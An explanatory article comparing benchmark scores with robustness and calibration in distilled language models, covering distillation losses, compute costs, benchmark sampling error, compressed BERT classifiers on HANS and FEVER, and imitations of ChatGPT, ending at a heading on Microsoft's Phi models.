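# Small distilled language models: benchmark scores compared with robustness

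## What distillation is and what it means to match a larger model

Knowledge distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually much larger, and the goal is a student that does most of the same work at a fraction of the running cost. By 2026 distillation has become an ordinary step in building small models, and students often score close to their teachers on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A close score does not show how the student behaves when it is attacked, given an unfamiliar problem, or asked how confident it is in an answer.

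A recent case is Inkling-Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released on 30 July 2026 as an open-weights model, so anyone may download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), it performs comparably to Inkling, the company's larger model, at a quarter of the size. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and Inkling-Small has 276 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (a word or piece of a word). Inkling uses 41 billion parameters per token and Inkling-Small uses 12 billion. Although Inkling-Small is smaller than its teacher, Inkling, it is larger than most of the students that researchers have studied, which have between a hundred million and some tens of billions of parameters.

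The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, got much the same result as the developer. The news site The Decoder reported the index scores as 40 for Inkling-Small and 41 for Inkling. Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured how often each model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, and Inkling-Small did slightly better.

| Test | What it measures | Inkling-Small | Inkling | Reported by |
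|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | several benchmarks combined | 40 | 41 | The Decoder |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 31.6% | 29.7% | Thinking Machines |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 89% | 87% | The Decoder |
| GDPval-AA v2 | office work (Elo rating) | 1269 | 1238 | Thinking Machines |
| τ³-Banking | customer service for a bank | 15.5% | 23.7% | Thinking Machines |
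| Hallucination rate | wrong answers as a share of all answers that were not right (lower is better) | 57% | 63% | Artificial Analysis |

The two models tie on average, but their scores differ on individual tests. Inkling-Small is a little ahead on academic questions and about a third lower on the banking tasks, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling "maintains an advantage on knowledge coverage and factuality". Distillation was also only part of the small model's training. The company changed the pretraining data, distilled an earlier version of the model partly from Inkling, and then ran two more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) on coding tasks. Inkling's own final training phase used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

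### Four ways to distil

At each step a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. The most direct form of distillation trains the student to reproduce $p$ in full. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores $z_v$, one for each token $v$, and a temperature $T$ sets how sharply the scores turn into probabilities:

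$$p_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Take three candidate tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0. A temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and a temperature of 2 gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The higher temperature brings out how the teacher ranks the options it considers unlikely, and a good deal of what the student can learn lies there. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

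$$L_{\text{KL}}=T^2\sum_t\sum_v p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's everywhere. The gradients used to update the parameters shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ when the temperature rises, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

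Companies that sell access to a model seldom reveal its full probabilities, so many developers fine-tune on text alone. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, often with a reasoning trace (the written intermediate steps before an answer), and the student learns to make those texts more probable. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text $y$:

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

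The two losses are closely related because the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ over everything the teacher might write equals the KL divergence at $T=1$ plus the entropy of the teacher's outputs, a term the student cannot change. Each written answer is only one sample from the teacher's distribution, while the KL loss uses the whole distribution, so the text method needs more examples to convey the same information.

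In both methods, as developers usually apply them, the student reads text that somebody else wrote. In use it has to continue its own text, slips included, and it has had no practice at that. On-policy distillation deals with the mismatch by letting the student write the answer while the teacher scores it token by token. A common form of the loss is

$$L_{\text{on-policy}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

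The student's penalty for a token is small if the teacher also assigns that token a high probability, and large if it does not. This gives the student a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer.

This last formula swaps $p$ and $q$, which makes the on-policy loss the reverse KL divergence, whereas $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the forward KL divergence. Forward KL trains the student to cover every continuation to which the teacher gives meaningful probability. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on a few continuations that the teacher rates highly. Neither direction is always better. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the two using students trained on text they generated themselves, and scored the results by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. For a 3-billion-parameter student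 and a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the OpenLLaMA family, the average score was 22.3 with forward KL and 26.4 with reverse KL. For a pair of GPT-2 models, forward KL scored higher, with 16.1 against 15.1 for reverse KL.

They also describe a way distillation could damage calibration. Either loss makes the student match the teacher even where the teacher is uncertain, so a student that had sensible probabilities can lose them. In one of their OpenLLaMA runs, the teacher's supervision brought a median gain of 4% where the teacher was confident and 0.5% where it was not. Their remedy chooses between the two directions for each token according to which model is more confident, and it can skip an update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. On each of five teacher–student pairs, it scored at most 0.2 points below the best alternative. These scores measure word overlap,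 so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

The remaining way to distil is to pretrain a student on synthetic text, such as textbooks and exercises that a stronger model wrote. The loss is again $L_{\text{text}}$, but the student starts from random parameters, whereas a fine-tuned student has usually been pretrained on trillions of words of mostly human text. If most of the training data is synthetic, it will largely lack whatever nobody thought to ask the teacher for. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known examples of this approach.

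### What distillation saves

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, calculated that creating a distilled model of 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart. Their example is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose teacher is a reasoning model of 685 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training it takes about six. The calculation in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* assumes 800,000 teacher-written samples, about 600 million tokens in all:

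- Teacher writes the samples: $2\times(685\times10^9)\times(600\times10^6)=8.22\times10^{20}$ operations
- Student trains on them: $6\times(8\times10^9)\times(600\times10^6)=2.88\times10^{19}$ operations
- Total: about $8.5\times10^{20}$ operations

Generating text with the teacher model accounts for nearly 97% of the total computation. By the same rule, training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 35 trillion tokens takes $1.7\times10^{24}$ operations, about 2,000 times that total.

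The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to pretrain the student. The student started as Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already pretrained. The omission is reasonable for a developer who can download both models for free, but it understates the total compute needed to produce the student. Distillation added about 0.05% to the compute for an ordinary model. The token count also looks low, at 750 tokens per sample, since reasoning traces often run to several thousand. If the samples were ten times as long, distillation would still reduce compute about 200-fold.

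Wani and colleagues add that distilled models of this kind reason at least as well as standard models ten times their size. If that holds in every respect that matters to a user, distillation has almost no downside.

### Equal scores and equal robustness

Benchmark parity means that a small model scores within a stated margin of a larger one on a standard test. Developers often leave the margin out. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion parameters, on 20 November 2026. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). In *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the company wrote that Mini "approaches" the score of the "much larger" Small on PMPP-Hard, a test of writing fast code for computer chips, but the sentence does not specify how close the scores are.

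"Larger" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to total or active parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that the model ties with Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B while using five to six times fewer active parameters. The three models have similar total parameter counts, at 26, 27 and 33 billion respectively. Inkling 2 Mini is therefore a small model matching larger ones for a buyer short of computing time, but not for one short of memory.

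Two models that tie on one version of a test may not tie on another version or on a different test. Inkling-Small scored 40 on the Intelligence Index in July. In November, Thinking Machines announced a score of 31 for Inkling 2 Small and described that as far above the scores of all its previous models, so the scale must have changed in between.

Robustness parity is a stricter standard. A small model meets it if attacks, alterations and unfamiliar inputs reduce its performance no more than they reduce the larger model's, and if it is no worse calibrated. Ordinary benchmark scores give little information about either condition.

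A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Because a mathematics test contains no harmful requests, a student could equal its teacher on every problem and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that the teacher resists.

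The student may still fail at the skill the benchmark tests when inputs are unfamiliar. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it differs in kind from those a model trained on. They also use perturbations, which are changes to a question that leave its correct answer the same or recomputable, such as new names and numbers in an arithmetic problem. A student that has learned its teacher's routine for a familiar type of problem, but not whatever lets the teacher adapt that routine, will match the teacher on the original questions and score lower on the altered ones.

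Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two models that each answer 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly get the same score, even if the average stated confidence is 70% for one and 95% for the other. A user who relies on stated confidence to decide which answers to check will do much worse with the second model.

A fair test of robustness should compare two models with equal benchmark scores. Suppose a large model falls from 90% to 80% on altered questions and a small one falls from 50% to 40%. Both lost ten points, but the large model lost 11% of its correct answers and the small one lost 20%. However, the large model's errors doubled, while the small one's rose by a fifth. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the measure used, unless both start from the same score. In jailbreak tests, a low attack success rate can also reflect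 low ability, because a weak model may be unable to produce a competent harmful answer even when the jailbreak works. Where no equal pair exists, researchers can plot robustness against ordinary scores for many models and see whether the distilled ones fall below the overall trend.

### How little a tie on a small test proves

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a score on a small sample is imprecise. If a model can answer a proportion $p$ of some kind of question, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

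$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A year's AIME, an American school mathematics contest that developers often quote, has 30 questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. The variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of the difference between two such scores is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 11.8 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference then extends 23 points either way. Two models that both get 21 of 30 right could therefore differ by 20 points in true accuracy.

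Comparing two models question by question reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose that of 30 questions, both models solve 18, both miss 6, and each solves 3 that the other misses. Both score 70%, they disagree on 6 questions, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt6/30$, or 8.2 points. Independent models with the same scores would disagree on about 12.6 questions, which gives a standard error of 11.8 points. This calculation requires results for each question, and announcements usually include only totals.

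Even with pairing, 30 questions are far too few. If two models both score 70%, estimating the difference between them to within three points either way at 95% confidence takes about 1,800 questions when their results are independent, and about 900 when the correlation between their results is one half. The shorter the test, the more likely it is to show "no significant difference" even when the models differ.

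Recent releases show how uncertain benchmark comparisons can be. One of the coding tests on which Thinking Machines compares Inkling 2 Mini with its rivals, SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, has 51 tasks. Inkling 2 Mini scored 77.9% on it, according to *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes tools for running models locally. The standard error from the choice of tasks alone could be as much as 5.8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has over 2,000 text-only questions, Inkling-Small leads Inkling by 1.9 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points if the two models' results aren't paired by question. Even the 8.2-point gap between the two models on τ³-Banking would need about 185 tasks to reach two standard errors.

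This arithmetic doesn't account for differences in how people run the tests. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka pointed out that several of the scores compared with Inkling's came from outside reports, while Inkling's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, came from the company's own testing software. He considers small gaps between scores from different setups hard to interpret.

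### Four explanations of a gap

A student may tie with a larger model on a benchmark but do clearly worse on a robustness test that has enough questions to rule out chance. This gap has at least four possible causes, which call for different remedies.

**Contamination, or tuning to the test.** Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in training data. In distillation, a developer may carefully filter the student's own data and still pass on test questions that the teacher memorised and reproduced. Tuning to the test is a milder form, in which a developer selects training data or versions of a model because they raise one particular score. Either way, the published score is too high, and the student never really matched the larger model. The evidence is a drop in score on new questions of the same kind, or on a held-out test, whose questions are unpublished.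 Someone has to check that the new questions are no harder than the old ones, and the larger model has to take them too, since it may also have seen the old ones.

Two models can get the same score because a test is too easy to separate them, which is called a ceiling effect. If both score 97% on school arithmetic, the tie is almost no evidence about which is better at mathematics. If one then does worse on altered problems, it may simply be weaker at mathematics rather than less robust. A harder test of the same skill, without attacks or alterations, can help distinguish these explanations. If the gap appears there too, a difference in ability is enough to explain it.

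Distilled models may be less robust simply because they are small. A small network has less room for facts, and perhaps for whatever keeps a model steady under pressure. Comparing them with small models that were not distilled would test this. If both show the same weakness at the same benchmark score, distillation is not the cause. Size can also mean either the number of parameters or the amount of computation per token, and experiments can vary the two separately. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for each token, and Thinking Machines built a research model in which the number of passes can vary. More passes improved the research model's results on tests with very long inputs but not on four tests of knowledge. The company concludes that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters. The experiment shows only that extra computation does not add facts, because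 the parameter count stayed fixed throughout. But the result fits the pattern in Inkling-Small, which keeps up with its teacher in reasoning and trails it in knowledge.

A student model may also be weaker because the teacher outputs collected for its training left something out. A set of a million worked mathematics solutions contains no refusals of harmful requests and few admissions of ignorance, and a student trained only on that set may lose behaviors it had before. This is the most hopeful of the four explanations because a developer can fix it. To test it, a developer can add the missing data and change nothing else. If some thousands of refusals close the gap in a model of the same size, size was not the obstacle. A developer can also fine-tune a large model on the same narrow data. If it develops the same weakness, the data is the more likely cause.

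These causes can operate together, and they are hard to separate by comparing released models. Inkling-Small differs from Inkling in size, pretraining data and amount of reinforcement learning, so its shortfall on the banking tasks could come from any of these. Researchers can identify a cause much more reliably by training models themselves and varying one factor at a time, but these experiments mostly involve models far smaller and weaker than the ones people use.

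## Compressed BERT classifiers and imitations of ChatGPT, 2021 to 2023

Researchers were comparing the robustness of student and teacher models before ChatGPT existed. The teacher was usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A developer adds a small classification layer to BERT and fine-tunes the combined model on labelled examples. The model then assigns a probability to each possible label instead of writing an answer. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT in several ways and measured whether accuracy fell further on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

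They used three tasks. In MNLI, the model predicts whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it predicts whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. In QQP, it predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Each task has a development set from the same source as its training data, which gives the ordinary benchmark score, and one or two out-of-distribution tests on which common shortcuts fail.

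The test for MNLI is HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). A model can do well on MNLI by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The shortcut fails when, for example, the first sentence is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctors". Shortcuts of this kind give the right answer on half of HANS's pairs, so a model that always relies on them scores 50%, the same as guessing.

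FEVER has two such tests of 712 examples each, in which a model can no longer infer the answer from the wording of the claim alone. QQP has two sets called PAWS, with 677 and 8,000 pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

### Compressed models on familiar and unfamiliar tests

The teacher, BERT-base, has 109 million parameters in 12 layers. DistilBERT and MiniLM, which other researchers had distilled from it during pretraining, have 66 million each, about 40% fewer. Du and colleagues fine-tuned both on each task without further distillation. They also pruned BERT by setting between 20% and 70% of its weights to zero, starting with the smallest. In a separate experiment, they removed 28 of its 144 attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. To test the effect of size alone, they fine-tuned BERT's first six layers and a six-layer model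 pretrained from scratch, each with 66 million parameters.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, on each development set and one of its out-of-distribution tests.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER symmetric, v1 | QQP | PAWS-wiki | Mean relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109M | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 | 1 |
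| 40% pruned | 65.4M | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 46.6 | 1.101 |
| 70% pruned | 32.7M | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 1.127 |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 66M | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 | 1.162 |
| BERT's first six layers | 66M | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 | 1.155 |
| Six layers from scratch | 66M | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 | 1.130 |

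The last column is their measure of relative robustness. For each model they took the share of its accuracy that disappears on the out-of-distribution test, and divided it by the same share for BERT:

$$\Delta=\frac{A_{\text{dev}}-A_{\text{ood}}}{A_{\text{dev}}},\qquad F_{\text{bias}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT}}}$$

BERT loses 29.0% of its MNLI accuracy on HANS and the 40%-pruned model loses 34.9%, a relative bias of 1.204. A value above 1 means the compressed model loses proportionally more than BERT. Every compressed model was above 1 on every task.

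Relative bias is a flawed measure. Increasing pruning from 60% to 70% lowered it on MNLI from 1.266 to 1.249, even though accuracy on HANS also fell, because the benchmark score fell faster. The measure also has a practical upper limit of 1.40, the value for a model that matched BERT on MNLI and guessed on HANS. DistilBERT's published value is 1.289, or 1.304 when recalculated from the accuracies, which is not far below that limit.

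Comparing models with equal benchmark scores is safer. One of the models with 28 attention heads removed scored 84.2% on MNLI, the same as BERT, but 53.7% on HANS, where BERT scored 59.8%. On FEVER, a 60%-pruned model scored 86.3% against BERT's 86.2%, but trailed it by 2.0 and 1.2 points on the two symmetric tests. Both compressed models matched BERT on the benchmark but were less robust, though the gaps on FEVER are small for tests of 712 examples.

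BERT itself was not robust, however. On HANS, it scored 9.8 points above chance and DistilBERT scored 1.2 points above, so DistilBERT lost nearly all of BERT's small advantage. On PAWS-wiki, which has only two possible answers, BERT got fewer than half right and DistilBERT did almost as well. BERT's score was already so low that DistilBERT had little room to do worse.

The student's lag in robustness is clearer with a stronger teacher. In *How to Select One Among All?*, Li, Rashid and colleagues (2021) used RoBERTa-large as the teacher, an improved version of BERT with 355 million parameters that scored 90.2% on MNLI and 78.2% on HANS. Their students started from DistilRoBERTa, which has 82 million parameters. The best of several distillation methods brought the student within 3.0 points of its teacher on MNLI but left it 9.6 points behind on HANS.

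Chance differences between training runs also affect these scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the classification layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on one of the six categories in HANS they ranged from 5% to 55%. That category alone can move the overall HANS score by about 8 points, nearly as much as DistilBERT's whole shortfall of 8.6. Averaging three runs reduces this noise but does not remove it, so differences of two or three points on HANS between two compressed models mean little. The agreement across tasks and compression methods is better evidence than any single score.

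### Is distillation to blame, or size?

Du and colleagues conclude that small size does not fully explain the weakness and that compression plays a significant part. Their main evidence is that the six-layer model pretrained from scratch had a mean relative bias of 1.130, against about 1.16 for the two distilled models of the same size. This small difference comes mostly from MNLI, and on QQP the two distilled models had lower relative bias than the model pretrained from scratch. BERT's first six layers, used without distillation, scored 1.155. On HANS, the test behind the MNLI figures, all four 66-million-parameter models were essentially tied, with scores between 51.2% and 52.2%.

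Li and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. DistilRoBERTa scored 58.6% on HANS when they fine-tuned it on labels alone, and between 61.2% and 68.6% when a teacher also guided the fine-tuning. Distillation on the task therefore made a small model more robust than ordinary training did, though still less robust than the teacher. DistilRoBERTa is itself a product of distillation, so the comparison covers only the fine-tuning stage. Small size explains these results better than distillation does. But parameter count doesn't fully explain them, since the 40%-pruned BERT has as many parameters as DistilBERT and scored 3.5 points higher on HANS. The pruned model kept all 12 of BERT's layers, which may matter more than the total number of parameters.

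Deliberate attacks gave less information. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, used TextFooler, a program that replaces words with similar ones until the model changes its answer. The attack cut MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 8.1% for BERT and from 82.4% to 5.9% for DistilBERT. Both models scored so close to zero that the attack barely separates them. Li and colleagues' test was too easy. They pooled and filtered examples that TextFooler had made against each of their models, and BERT scored higher on the resulting MNLI set (89.8%) than on the ordinary one (84.6%).

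Xu and colleagues also found that storing BERT's weights at lower precision after training raised its accuracy under attack to 40.2%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary MNLI by 3.8 points. Further fine-tuning brought accuracy under attack back down to 7.1%. They also found that DistilBERT gave the same label as BERT, its teacher, on only 88.9% of examples, even though the two models' scores were about two points apart.

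### The shortcut explanation and a remedy

To explain the lag, Du and colleagues used an existing division of MNLI's development set into easy and hard examples. Other researchers had trained a model on only the second sentence of each pair. Without the first sentence, its correct answers must usually come from cues in the wording, such as a "not" that tends to go with contradictions. The 5,488 examples it classified correctly are the easy ones, and the other 4,302 are hard.

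Du and colleagues then pruned BERT. With 40% of its weights removed, it scored 91.0% on the easy examples and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. With 85% removed, the gap was 22.7 points. Compressed models also tended to be overconfident on easy examples. Du and colleagues argue that a compressed network fits the examples that a shortcut can solve and learns too little from the rest. The benchmark contains many easy examples, so its scores hide the loss, which shows up on HANS.

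The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Any damage to a model would probably make it fail on hard examples before easy ones, whether or not it came to depend more on shortcuts. One could test the explanation by discouraging the shortcut and seeing whether robustness returns, and the proposed remedy comes close to doing that.

It works in two stages. The first estimates how hard each training example is without human labels. They pruned BERT to five levels, recorded the loss of each pruned version on every example, and took the variance $v_i$ of the five losses. An easy example has a similar loss at every level, while a hard one has a loss that changes as the network shrinks. Sorting the development set in this way agreed with the existing easy and hard labels 82.8% of the time. They then rescaled the variance into a difficulty score $d_i$ between a minimum $\alpha$ and 1:

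$$d_i=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_i-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

In the second stage a fine-tuned BERT acts as teacher, and the difficulty score controls how confident its targets are. If the teacher gives label $j$ the probability $p_{ij}$, the student's target is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}^{\,d_i}}{\sum_k p_{ik}^{\,d_i}}$$

This is the same as distilling each example at its own temperature, $1/d_i$. The minimum $d_i$ for MNLI was 0.5, which would turn teacher probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% on an easy example into 76.5%, 15.7% and 7.8%. For the hardest example, $d_i$ is 1 and the target doesn't change. The softer targets push the student less strongly toward high confidence on examples that a shortcut can solve. All examples keep the same weight in the loss, 90% of which comes from these targets and 10% from the true labels.

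The remedy raised MiniLM's accuracy on HANS from 51.4% to 57.8%, closing about three quarters of the gap to BERT, and slightly raised its accuracy on MNLI. Ordinary distillation during fine-tuning reached only 53.7% on HANS, and two methods that give hard examples more weight reached 55.6% and 55.7%. The remedy closed 84% and 68% of the gap on FEVER's symmetric tests, but only 0.2 points of the 2.1-point gap on PAWS-wiki. MiniLM's accuracy rose by 1.7 points on hard MNLI examples and fell by 0.3 on easy ones, as expected if the shortcut explanation is right.

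MiniLM reached about 58% on HANS without any change in its number of parameters, so its small size cannot have prevented that score earlier. Training was at least part of the problem. The comparison with its teacher, BERT, is somewhat generous to MiniLM, though, because only MiniLM received the remedy, which might have raised BERT's score too.

### Imitating ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave developers a much more capable teacher, but they had access only to its text output. Within months, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers rated their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitations to test such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

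"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" started from three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Its broad training set combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. It trained the models on portions of this set ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

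About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Three workers judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Ties count in the imitation's favor, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. Two equally good models that tied on a fifth of the prompts would each score 60%. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, which excluded a kind of task on which errors are easy to prove.

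However, broad imitation did not raise accuracy above the base model's, and sometimes lowered it, on the automatic benchmarks MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (short programs) and Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia). More imitation data did not help. The final version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), adds GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and reports the same outcome. Scores did rise steadily with larger base models.

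Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and 200,000 summaries of online posts, then trained separate models on each set. The table compares these models with the broad imitations. The summary scores again measure word overlap, this time for summaries of news articles.

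| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions (%) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | narrow | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | narrow | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT narrowly closed 7 of the 11 points between the two models on Natural Questions, while training it to imitate ChatGPT broadly widened the gap by 5 points.

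### Why style transferred and knowledge did not

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely imitation models matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and to 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, the imitation model explains a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary, but nearly every statement is wrong.

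The difference arises because every ChatGPT answer is an example of ChatGPT's tone and layout, so even a small sample teaches them thoroughly, while a particular fact may appear once or not at all. Gudibande and colleagues estimate that the imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. They argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They also warn that training a student to state facts it has not learned may teach it to guess, which could affect its calibration.

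This account also fits the narrow results. Six thousand questions cannot contain the answers to most of Natural Questions, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give the short answers that score well on the test. Some of the loss after broad training may also come from format, because conversational answers score poorly on an exact-match test. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The summarization results fit the account too. A summary takes its facts from the article the model is given, and there broad imitation helped the 7-billion-parameter model almost as much as narrow imitation did.

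The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's safety behavior as well as its style. They produced less toxic text than their base models because ChatGPT's answers included polite refusals. That result comes from ordinary prompts, so it does not show whether the models would remain as cautious when faced with a jailbreak.

Benchmarks revealed the weaknesses of the ChatGPT imitations, although these models are often cited as proof that distilled models only look good on benchmarks. They matched ChatGPT only in human ratings. The crowd workers' prompts left little room to distinguish better models, and fluent answers got similar marks whether they were right or wrong. Using a strong model as the judge did not solve the problem, as GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. The BERT experiments bear more directly on whether distilled models are as robust as their teachers, because the student matched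 its teacher on a standard test but fell behind on a different one.

### From answers to reasoning traces

Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, including two researchers from the BERT study, replied within weeks in *Orca*. They agreed that imitation models were weaker than their ratings suggested: GPT-4 ratings had put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but it reached only 48% of ChatGPT's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But they thought better imitation data could fix this, so they collected 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4 to a wide range of tasks, with instructions such as to think step by step and justify each step. Their 13-billion-parameter model, Orca, matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard and trailed it by about 5 points on professional and academic exams.

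Orca shows that imitation can raise scores on automatic reasoning tests, but not whether the explanations in its training set caused the gain, because that set was also far larger and more varied than earlier ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also note that ChatGPT's training data may have included BIG-Bench questions, which would make its score an unreliable standard.

Later work kept the explanations but used much smaller datasets. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two collections of reasoning traces, s1 with 1,000 examples and LIMO with 817. LIMO's examples average 7,126 tokens, for a total of about 5.8 million, or about a twenty-fifth of the largest ChatGPT imitation set. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), traces like these are enough to give compact models strong reasoning performance.

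This is consistent with the earlier finding about knowledge. So few examples can hardly teach much new mathematics, so the student must rely mostly on what it learned in pretraining. The students of 2025 also started from far better base models than LLaMA. Training on mathematics traces is narrow imitation, the kind that had worked in 2023. The traces add the procedure, so the student practises the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

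Students can still copy the teacher's long, unnecessary reasoning along with its method, as *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* notes. *TraceForge* (2026) cites experiments in which students learned better from artificially reconstructed traces than from answers alone, and sometimes better than from the teacher's original traces. Small models trained on reasoning traces, such as DeepSeek-R1's students, scored high on the automatic benchmarks that had revealed the weaknesses of the ChatGPT imitations, so finding their weaknesses now required problems they had not seen.

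## Microsoft's Phi models and others on newly written mathematics problems

Microsoft's Phi models have long achieved benchmark scores that normally require a much larger model. Microsoft trains them largely on text written by stronger models, including many exercises, some of which might be reworded test questions. Researchers can check for this by testing the models on new questions of the same kind.

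### Textbooks written by a stronger model

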